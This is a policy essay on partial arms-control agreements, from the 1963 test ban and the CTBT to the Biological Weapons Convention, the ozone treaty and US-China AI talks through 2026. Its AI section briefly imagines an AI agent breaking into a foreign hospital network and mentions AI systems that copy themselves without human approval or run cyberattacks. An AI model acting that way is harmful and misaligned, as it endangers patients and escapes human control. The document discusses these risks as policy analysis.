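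China tested a weapon four days after the NPT was made permanent. On 13 June, the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests. Iran's ambassador in Geneva said that the nuclear powers' wish to extend the treaty had done more to deter testing than their moratoria had. The timing of the tests supports this view. Other countries' influence fell sharply once the treaty was permanent and the nuclear powers no longer needed their votes.

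However, they had obtained a date, which the 1963 promise lacked. For three decades, governments had faced few consequences for ignoring that promise. The NPT's expiry gave countries a reason to demand that the nuclear powers act on it.

### The negotiation in Geneva

One of the main disputes was over very small explosions. In mid-1995, the Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tons. Two physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, argued that designers could use explosions of 100 to 200 tons to check parts of new weapons. John Foster of the Pentagon had made a similar point at the 1973 Senate hearing.

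The French announcement set off protests in many countries, and Clinton received tens of thousands of letters calling for a complete ban. On 4 August, a panel of scientists with close ties to the weapons laboratories reported that very small tests would add little to the safety of existing warheads. That month, the United States and France both agreed to ban explosions of any size.

The laboratories had also received a well-funded program in return, stockpile stewardship, which the government set up in 1994 to maintain warheads without exploding them. Under the 1963 safeguards, the government had promised more underground tests. This time it paid the laboratories to do other work, which gave some of their scientists a reason to accept the end of testing.

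Verification, the subject on which earlier talks had failed, was easier to settle. The negotiators designed a worldwide monitoring system of 321 stations to detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the air and water, and radioactive particles or gases. They intended it to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere, and expected it to catch many smaller ones. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve an on-site inspection. The council would decide case by case, as Soviet delegates had proposed in 1958, but without the veto they had wanted.

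The most damaging argument was about when the treaty would take effect. Britain, Russia and China insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan, the three countries outside the NPT that could build nuclear weapons, ratify it first. Many other governments preferred to require a set number of ratifications from any countries, or to let a conference waive the requirement. The chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, settled on a list of 44 states that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors, all of which had to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

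India objected to this attempt to force it to join, and wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons within ten years. Indian diplomats argued that the ban would leave those powers free to improve their arsenals with the data and computers they already had. Chinese experts had made a similar argument against the partial ban in 1963, but by 1996 China had built its own arsenal and opposed it. China carried out its last nuclear test on 29 July and announced a moratorium on testing from 30 July.

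India vetoed the treaty in Geneva, where decisions require consensus. Australia then took the text directly to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the delegates that India would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, nor later."

A simpler solution may have been available. According to a former American official whom Johnson cites, Moscow privately suggested that if the conference failed, the five recognized nuclear powers should sign the treaty first and then invite others to join. The partial ban had worked that way, needing only three ratifications and entering into force 66 days after it was signed. Washington wanted a treaty negotiated by all the countries in Geneva and did not pursue the idea.

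### How much did the 1963 treaty contribute?

The partial ban contributed most clearly to the text of the CTBT, which prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion." This is almost exactly the 1963 wording, without the list of environments. The preamble also recalls the promise that the three governments made in 1963. Australia's proposal to use the 1963 wording gave negotiators a compromise when they were arguing about how much to ban, though they could surely have found other words.

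The 1963 promise mattered more, mainly because the NPT repeated it. Mexico and others could argue that the nuclear powers had already agreed to what was being asked of them. The amendment conference also depended entirely on the partial ban, but Johnson gives it less weight as a cause of the CTBT than the moratoria, the end of the Cold War and the approaching NPT decision. That seems right, because the conference changed no government's policy, while the American moratorium ended the opposition that had kept a total ban out of formal negotiations.

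Most of these causes would have existed without the partial ban. If the superpowers had stopped atmospheric tests in 1963 without signing anything, Gorbachev would still have faced the Kazakh protests and a failing economy, and Congress would still have controlled the budget for testing. There would probably still have been an NPT with a 1995 deadline, though its members would have had a weaker claim to a test ban.

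Johnson also thinks the partial ban did harm. She writes that much of the force behind a total ban "was dissipated once testing had gone underground." The protests of 1989 to 1992 support her account of public opinion, but they are weaker evidence that more public anger would have brought a total ban earlier. The Kazakh movement succeeded as the Soviet state was breaking up, and Congress acted after the Soviet Union had dissolved, when Russia was not testing. When Gorbachev stopped testing in 1985, with the Cold War still on, the Reagan administration kept testing.

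The partial ban therefore probably made a total ban somewhat less likely for decades, then somewhat easier to negotiate in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War mattered more than either effect.

### A treaty that has not entered into force

Clinton signed the CTBT on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Republican opponents argued that other countries could cheat and that the United States might need tests to modernize its weapons. The resolution included six safeguards. Safeguards had helped win over the Joint Chiefs in 1963, but this time they did not persuade enough senators. Clinton promised to continue the testing moratorium, and later presidents also continued it, but none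 of them got the treaty through the Senate.

Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000. In November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it withdrew that ratification, and President Vladimir Putin pointed out that the United States had never ratified. Russia remains a signatory.

By the autumn of 2026, 188 countries had signed the 1996 treaty and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required still had none in effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States had signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not. Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from entering into force, so a rule meant to bring in three reluctant countries has also allowed several others to block it.

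The monitoring system already works. With only part of its network complete, it detected North Korea's small first test in 2006. But inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, which makes very small explosions harder to investigate.

### Threats and accusations since 2025

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. It was unclear what he meant, and statements by the vice president and the secretary of defense did not clarify it. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast episode, Lewis and Stein (2025) noted that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took the order to refer to missiles.

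The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied that there were plans to resume nuclear explosions. In late September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations reported that the United States had conducted none since the announcement and that Trump had not repeated it. Specialists had warned that a resumption would benefit other countries more than the United States. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, described their concern that rivals would also test and catch up with American knowledge of nuclear weapons.

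Russian officials blame Washington for the 1996 treaty's failure to enter into force. According to the Russian business newspaper Kommersant (*Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026), the American approach has also put the voluntary moratorium in doubt.

The United States has also accused China and Russia of secretly conducting very small tests. The most specific charge, made in early 2026, is that China exploded a device at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, says that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations and that the available monitoring data on the 2020 event are inconclusive. Kimball campaigns for the treaty, but very small tests are indeed hard to verify. The CTBT bans even the smallest nuclear explosion, while its monitoring network was designed to detect explosions of about one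 kiloton. A weak signal could come from a nuclear device, ordinary explosives or an earthquake.

Muffled explosions are a problem again too. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize the kind of hidden test it suspects China of conducting. Kimball suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary measures at their test sites until formal inspections are possible. They have little incentive to cheat on a large scale, but without some access to the sites, a dispute over one faint signal could give a government an excuse to resume testing openly.

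### Testing above and below ground

As of October 2026, no country had openly tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea in September 2017. The table compares the last known tests in the open air with the last of any kind. It leaves out four American experiments from 1963 on accidents involving nuclear material.

| Country | Last open-air test | Last test of any kind | CTBT in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
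| United States | 1962 | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Russia (as the Soviet Union) | 1962 | 1990 | Signed, ratification withdrawn |
| Britain | 1958 | 1991 | Ratified |
| France | 1974 | 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 1980 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | None | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | None | 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | None | 2017 | Not signed |

No country has tested in the atmosphere, in space or under water since 1980, including those that never joined the partial ban. France stopped its atmospheric tests after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, where they cited the 1963 treaty even though France was not a party. The practice of not testing underground is newer and has had more exceptions. India and Pakistan tested within two years of the CTBT's signing, and North Korea has tested six times.

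The 1963 treaty has legal force and the CTBT does not, but that explains only part of the difference. An atmospheric test is easy to detect and spreads fallout over other countries. Governments that gave up atmospheric tests lost little because they could go on testing underground. A total ban leaves them nowhere to explode a weapon, so they must rely on computer models and laboratory experiments, which are most useful to countries with long records of past tests. The United States has conducted more than half of all nuclear explosions and so has less to gain from new ones than China, which has conducted 45.

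## Two other partial first agreements: biological weapons in 1972 and ozone in 1987

One treaty cannot show what partial agreements usually do, but two later treaties also began with part of a problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons and left chemical weapons for later talks. Governments took another 21 years to agree on a chemical weapons ban. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Within five years, governments had agreed to phase them out completely.

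### Separating germs from gas

Diplomats had dealt with chemical and biological weapons together since the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned their use in war. Most parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so the major powers kept stockpiles. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg argued in *The Control of Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1972) that the Protocol had even encouraged some of these powers to develop deadlier chemical weapons and store more of them.

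Some people saw the partial test ban as a model for further agreements. In July 1968, a member of the British parliament asked the government to explore a similar treaty on chemical and biological warfare (Hansard, 1968). The following month, Britain proposed that the disarmament committee in Geneva deal with biological weapons first. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, credits this proposal with helping to end the impasse.

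The British and later the Americans argued that chemical and germ weapons posed different risks. Armies had used gas in the First World War and now had large stocks of nerve gas, which a government could hide under a treaty without inspections. Nobody had realistically tested germ weapons in the field, and an epidemic could spread back to the attacker. Western governments were willing to risk some cheating on germ weapons to stop an arms race before it began.

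The Soviet Union replied that banning only biological weapons would make chemical ones seem legitimate. Egypt's delegate also objected, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1969). He said his government would not accept a biological treaty alone, even with the strong pledges Sweden had suggested to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. According to the American talking points *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), countries outside the two blocs more generally feared losing the chance to control chemical weapons, which they considered the more pressing problem.

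This prediction of pressure release came before the treaty existed. Lederberg reported that critics feared separating biological from chemical weapons would, "by reducing the stakes of chemical arms control failure," make such failure more likely. Egypt may have had other motives for making this argument, though the argument could still be right. Lederberg also found the evidence fairly persuasive that Egyptian forces had used mustard gas in Yemen between 1963 and 1967.

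The British delegate answered that stopping work on a biological treaty would not speed up a chemical one. Britain also amended its draft to commit all parties to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. In the final convention, this became Article IX, which calls for "early agreement" on a chemical ban. Unlike the promise in the 1963 treaty's preamble, Article IX is binding, but it too sets no deadline.

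President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. On 30 March 1971, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that chemical and biological weapons be banned together. Lederberg thought the Soviets probably did this because they wanted better relations with the West, rather than because they had changed their view of the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

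### A ban without inspectors

The convention forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Britain's draft would have sent complaints to the UN Secretary-General for investigation. Britain refused to sponsor the final draft, according to an August 1971 *Financial Times* headline in CBW Events' archive list, *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

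After signing the 1972 convention, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet violations in 1992. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the program in arguing against a formal AI agreement.

Separating biological and chemical weapons was not the main reason for this failure. The joint treaty that Moscow had wanted also contained no substantial verification, so it could have left the same program hidden and allowed secret stocks of nerve gas too. But separation made it easier for Western governments to sign without inspections, because they thought biological weapons had little military use.

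Adding inspections later proved very difficult. Talks on a binding protocol collapsed in August 2001 (Mathews, 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*). In 2022, the members set up a working group that could consider compliance, verification and legally binding measures. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress was unlikely given the international situation at the time.

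### Did separation delay the chemical ban?

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in 1997. Its members must destroy their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. International inspectors check the sites that governments declare, and a member that suspects cheating can request an inspection elsewhere at short notice. Chemical weapons, which were left out of the 1972 agreement, therefore ended up with a much stronger treaty than biological weapons.

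The 21-year wait fits the critics' prediction, but a verified ban on both biological and chemical weapons was not achievable in 1971. Moscow wanted a ban without substantial inspection, and Western governments would not give up nerve gas on those terms. Disagreement over inspection had also blocked a total test ban in 1963. Two later changes, neither caused by the 1972 convention, improved the prospects for a chemical weapons ban. Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted much more intrusive inspection in the late 1980s, and Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran that decade made a ban more urgent.

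The convention also did less than the partial test ban to remove what had alarmed people. The test ban ended most fallout, but a ban on germ weapons did not cover the chemicals behind much of the concern in the late 1960s. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 nerve gas from an army proving ground in Utah killed about 6,000 sheep. Concern about Vietnam would have faded with the war in any case.

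Article IX gave governments a commitment to cite when the chemical talks slowed, but the talks had begun without it and probably would have continued without it. Banning biological weapons separately therefore probably did little to delay the chemical ban or bring it about.

The separation may have done more harm on the biological side. If the two subjects had stayed together, negotiators in the early 1990s might have extended inspections to both. This is far from certain, because a laboratory may study the same microbe to make a vaccine or a weapon. Lederberg thought no country would accept the inspections needed to monitor all its work in microbiology. A joint negotiation could have failed over that problem, leaving no ban on producing either kind of weapon.

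### From half to all

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and industry, could rise into this layer and destroy it. The framework convention that governments signed in Vienna in 1985 required no specific cuts. In Montreal in 1987, developed countries agreed to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half its 1986 level by 1998–99. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

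New measurements soon showed more damage to the ozone layer than scientists had expected. In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out, due by 2000 in developed countries and 2010 in developing ones. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the developed countries' deadline to 1996. The protocol has since eliminated more than 98 percent of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting substances, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. In *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, the EPA expects the ozone layer to heal fully around the middle of this century.

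The treaty made it easy to act on new evidence. Panels of experts regularly report to the parties on the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion and the available alternatives. The parties can then use an "adjustment" to tighten limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment needs the votes of two-thirds of the parties, which since the London meeting must include majorities of both developed and developing countries (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*). Six months after formal notice, it binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A timeline by UNEP, the UN's environment program, shows that the adjustments agreed in London took effect in 1991, a year before the amendment agreed at the same meeting.

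Parties could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Developing countries received more time to switch to other chemicals and, starting in 1991, money from a special fund to help them do so. By September 1999, 170 states had joined.

Industry also came to support stricter rules. DuPont, a major CFC manufacturer, joined the call for international limits during the original negotiations. American companies already faced domestic restrictions and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Companies developing substitutes stood to gain because every new limit on CFCs would bring them customers. The substitutes were not ready at the start, and companies expected them to be expensive, but the switch cost far less than many had predicted.

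The protocol also led many companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016. A black market in banned CFCs also developed, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman mention a more recent rise in emissions of one of these CFCs from China.

### What the test ban lacked

The table compares the features that helped the parties strengthen the Montreal Protocol with those of the two weapons treaties.

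| Feature | Partial test ban (1963) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Montreal Protocol (1987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reviews | None | Conference after five years, others since | Regular scientific and technical assessments |
| Tighter limits without new ratification | No | No | Yes, for chemicals already covered |
| Trade restrictions on countries outside | None | None | Yes |
| Fund to help countries comply | None | None | Yes, from 1991 |
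| Alternative to the restricted activity | Underground tests | Other weapons | Substitute chemicals |

The 1963 treaty left underground testing as an alternative, but weapons laboratories that switched to it stood to lose those tests under a total ban. Companies that sold substitutes for CFCs, by contrast, could profit from a stricter ozone treaty.

Scheduled reviews might have helped the test ban. If the treaty had required regular scientific reports, Washington would have found it harder to leave its demand for seven inspections unreviewed for a decade while seismology improved. But the reports would not have overcome the Joint Chiefs' wish to keep testing. Reviews alone seem to achieve little, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention have held nine review conferences without agreeing on inspections.

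The other features would have been hard to include in 1963. Washington and Moscow insisted on a veto over amendments, so they would have been unlikely to let other countries tighten the limits on their weapons by a two-thirds vote. Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty would have applied to France, an American ally. A fund could have paid for seismic stations, but money was not the main reason governments wanted to test.

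*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental agreements and found that, after allowing for each treaty's length and age, each additional kind of trade restriction was associated with about 23 percent more amendments. Treaties with a fund tended to gain more new members but, less clearly, to have fewer amendments. The results fit the Montreal case, but they are correlations, and governments may write trade restrictions into treaties they already intend to strengthen. The five weapons agreements in the data were among the least likely to change.

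### Can shallow agreements deepen?

A theory from political science helps explain these differences. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define a treaty's depth as how much it changes governments' behavior from what it would have been without the treaty. They argue that governments mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little change. A deeper treaty gives governments more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment.

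They illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent can survive if a violation brings two rounds of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits this theory well. It required almost nothing of the United States, which had already renounced the weapons. It required much more of the Soviet Union, which had little reason to fear being caught or punished, and which cheated. The partial test ban also required more of the Soviet Union than of the United States, because the Soviets had done almost no underground testing. They complied anyway, since cheating would have been easy to detect and underground tests remained legal.

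The Montreal Protocol became much deeper and had trade restrictions to support it, as the theory would predict. But the restrictions mainly pressured countries outside the treaty. Cheaper substitutes also made compliance easier, which a model based only on punishment leaves out.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Scott Barrett argues that stricter limits are not enough unless a climate treaty also enforces participation and compliance. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for this. The biological convention was also narrow, but its limited scope did not make up for its lack of effective enforcement.

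*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that a small group of willing states can set a demanding standard and admit others later, instead of starting with everyone and settling for what the most reluctant will accept. The 1963 treaty started with three governments, but the small number did not help because none of the three wanted a demanding standard on underground tests. The ozone treaty became stricter while its membership grew to include nearly every country. Its voting rule kept a few reluctant members from blocking progress, and developing countries had later deadlines and financial help.

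### The first steps that failed

These comparisons have a serious selection problem. People remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded and the partial test ban because it was the first major nuclear agreement. Narrow proposals that never took effect and modest treaties that were never strengthened rarely become precedents.

A treaty drawn up in Washington in 1922 would have restricted poison gas, but France rejected it over unrelated provisions on submarines, and it never took effect. Negotiators reused its wording in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, so even a failed first agreement can help the next one. Governments never amended some environmental agreements, such as the 1950 convention on birds and the 1973 agreement on polar bears.

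Three well-known treaties therefore cannot show how often a partial agreement leads to a fuller one. They are more useful for studying how that happens, but even the best example, ozone, may be unusual. DeSombre calls it "remarkably particular" because scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly quickly, the chemicals were man-made and had limited uses, and their manufacturers could profit from replacing them.

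## The first American and Chinese steps on AI, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had no treaty on AI. In 2024 each had published one sentence about nuclear weapons, and in 2026 each had published three about a dialogue and an incident channel. American officials had also described a further understanding on military AI. Both countries take part in United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which have yet to produce any rules. Unlike the partial test ban, none of these steps has so far clearly made the parties stop something they had been doing.

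### Human control over nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asia Financial reported that China's separate official summary made the same point. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints both summaries.

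In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He also called it an important first step, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Kennedy had described the partial ban in much the same way.

The statement changed China's public position more than that of the United States. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. China agreed six months later.

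The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 promise also covered the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. The Lima wording leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret radar and satellite warnings, select targets or draft options for a leader. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would be relying on a false warning.

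The statement has no legal force. Nobody signed or ratified it, and it affirms a need without promising to act on it. Neither country can check the other's compliance. In 1963, each side could detect a forbidden explosion from a distance, but no instrument outside a country can show what software its nuclear command uses, and even an inspector allowed inside would learn only what was installed that day.

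Few leaders would want to give a machine this decision, so cheating may not be much of a danger. But for the same reason, the statement probably changed very little, which makes it shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms.

The leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner," but the American readout gives no date for further talks. Officials from the two countries had held one meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Donald Trump became president again in January 2025. He and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

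### A dialogue and an incident channel

Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced a little more. On 25 September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, as well as a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements.

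The American name is misleading, since "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial." The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still calls the subject AI. The texts also differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which was to take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

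The dialogue leaves both countries free to build, sell and use any AI system, and a government could break the agreement only by refusing to talk. Its one advantage over the Lima statement is a specific date that each side could hold the other to.

The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. If, for example, an AI agent run by a company in one country broke into a hospital network in the other, the second government would have to decide quickly whether this was an attack, and a call might help. But neither published text defines an incident or requires a government to report one, so a government could keep quiet about an accident that its rival had not noticed.

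American officials had announced plans for the line before the leaders met, so it did not result from bargaining at the summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make both points in *Before the first AI crisis*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization, and argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. But a dialogue would not give them the practice in "verified restraint" that Doty credited to the partial ban.

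The two leaders also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, while Xi said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). They agreed to meet twice more before the end of the year, once in each country.

### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

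The first of those meetings was in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Beijing had stated this general aim before, and it commits neither government to a particular rule.

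BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to establish guardrails. That description is too strong unless one of the governments publishes a text specifying them. The same report says that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before they met. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump's two positions are compatible, because a government can want a few rules with one rival and still oppose worldwide ones.

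The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

If Bessent's description is accurate, the understanding is much broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional weapons too. It is also vaguer. Some warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile automatically, since the crew may have only seconds to react. A sailor who switches on such a gun is involved in its use but does not approve each shot. It is unclear from Bessent's description whether that would be enough or whether a person must choose every target. Udinmwen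 (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Without a text, nobody can say what would violate it or check whether either side is complying.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

While the leaders met in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it covers. Each protocol binds only the countries that join it.

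The meeting ended after four in the morning on 21 November. The members told a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and report in 2028. The group's previous mandate, adopted in 2023, had asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument," according to UNODA (2025). The experts can now draft the document itself and must recommend whether it should be legally binding, which the members could not settle.

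日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the decision with the proposals that the members considered.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft ready for the 2027 meeting of members | 25 in 2027 |
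| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft ready for the 2028 meeting of members | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | A document of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of members | 10 a year |

The Americans argued that governments could put a non-binding document into effect at once and revise it as technology changed. They also said nobody had shown that autonomous weapons needed new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians. The seven countries replied, in effect, that governments should work through the remaining disagreements in a treaty negotiation, because another round of discussion would only repeat the last one.

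About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block them. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), at about two o'clock on the last night the draft called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

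Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both governments. But by his account, Russia was mainly responsible for the late changes of wording. Even if Russia had given in, the American preference for a non-binding document would still have been an obstacle to a protocol.

China's position was less clear. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee had passed a resolution urging the convention's members to start negotiating, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. Bessent's announcement about human involvement came three weeks later. A government can support human involvement and still dislike a particular treaty, but neither Washington nor Beijing had voted for negotiations that could have turned the principle into law.

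The Geneva decision does not yet restrict any weapon. But the members endorsed a report, adopted by the experts in September, that suggests what the rules might contain. It calls for commanders to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human control, limit the targets, area and duration of an attack, and be able to shut the weapon down where feasible. It also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The definition of autonomous weapons excludes those used in attacks where a person decides the specific target and the timing.

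The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants outright bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behavior users cannot predict. It complained that the September report mostly confirmed general principles of the law of war, which already apply to every weapon. After the conference, ICRC (2026) regretted that the members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

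Nobody has settled how to check compliance, which would be difficult because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that step. Investigators might learn more from the records of an attack, but the attacking army would usually hold them.

The experts will meet for two weeks in 2027, with the first week starting on 1 March. Any one country can still block their report. Supporters of the decision fairly describe it as an advance on the old mandate, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In 1995, the convention's members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them, and 111 countries had joined it by May 2026. The same approach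 would be harder now because some armies have already used armed drones that can strike targets on their own.

Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could go outside the convention, as Australia did when it took the CTBT to the General Assembly in 1996. The Assembly adopted the text, but the states that objected did not join. A treaty without the United States, Russia or China would have the same weakness.

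### Narrow proposals without an agreement

Several other proposals would restrict AI more directly. One would forbid AI systems that substantially help people make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, endorsed such a limit at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They also proposed limits on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and on systems that carry out serious cyberattacks on their own.

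The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to help other countries acquire biological weapons and requires them to ban these weapons on their own territory. It does not specify what a government must do about a company whose AI model could guide someone through making one. A new agreement could require developers to test models for this ability before release and to withhold or safeguard those that have it. Companies would remain free to build powerful models for other purposes.

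Enforcement would be easiest for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can block dangerous requests. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, other people can remove its safeguards and no government can recall the copies. An agreement would therefore need rules on which models developers may publish.

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The proposal addresses the convention's lack of inspectors, but it would not limit what AI systems can do.

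Shared testing has more government support. In November 2023, the United States and China signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognized risks from advanced AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and the European Union agreed in Seoul to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as AI helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. Later that year, the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other governments formed a network of public institutes that test AI models, and its members have run joint exercises. China was not a member.

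An American and Chinese version could start with common tests for a few dangerous abilities. Each country would run them on its own models and share the results, so neither would have to hand over a model. The results would be hard to trust, because a government could report only the favorable ones or test a weaker model. The tests would need protection, since a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may contain dangerous information.

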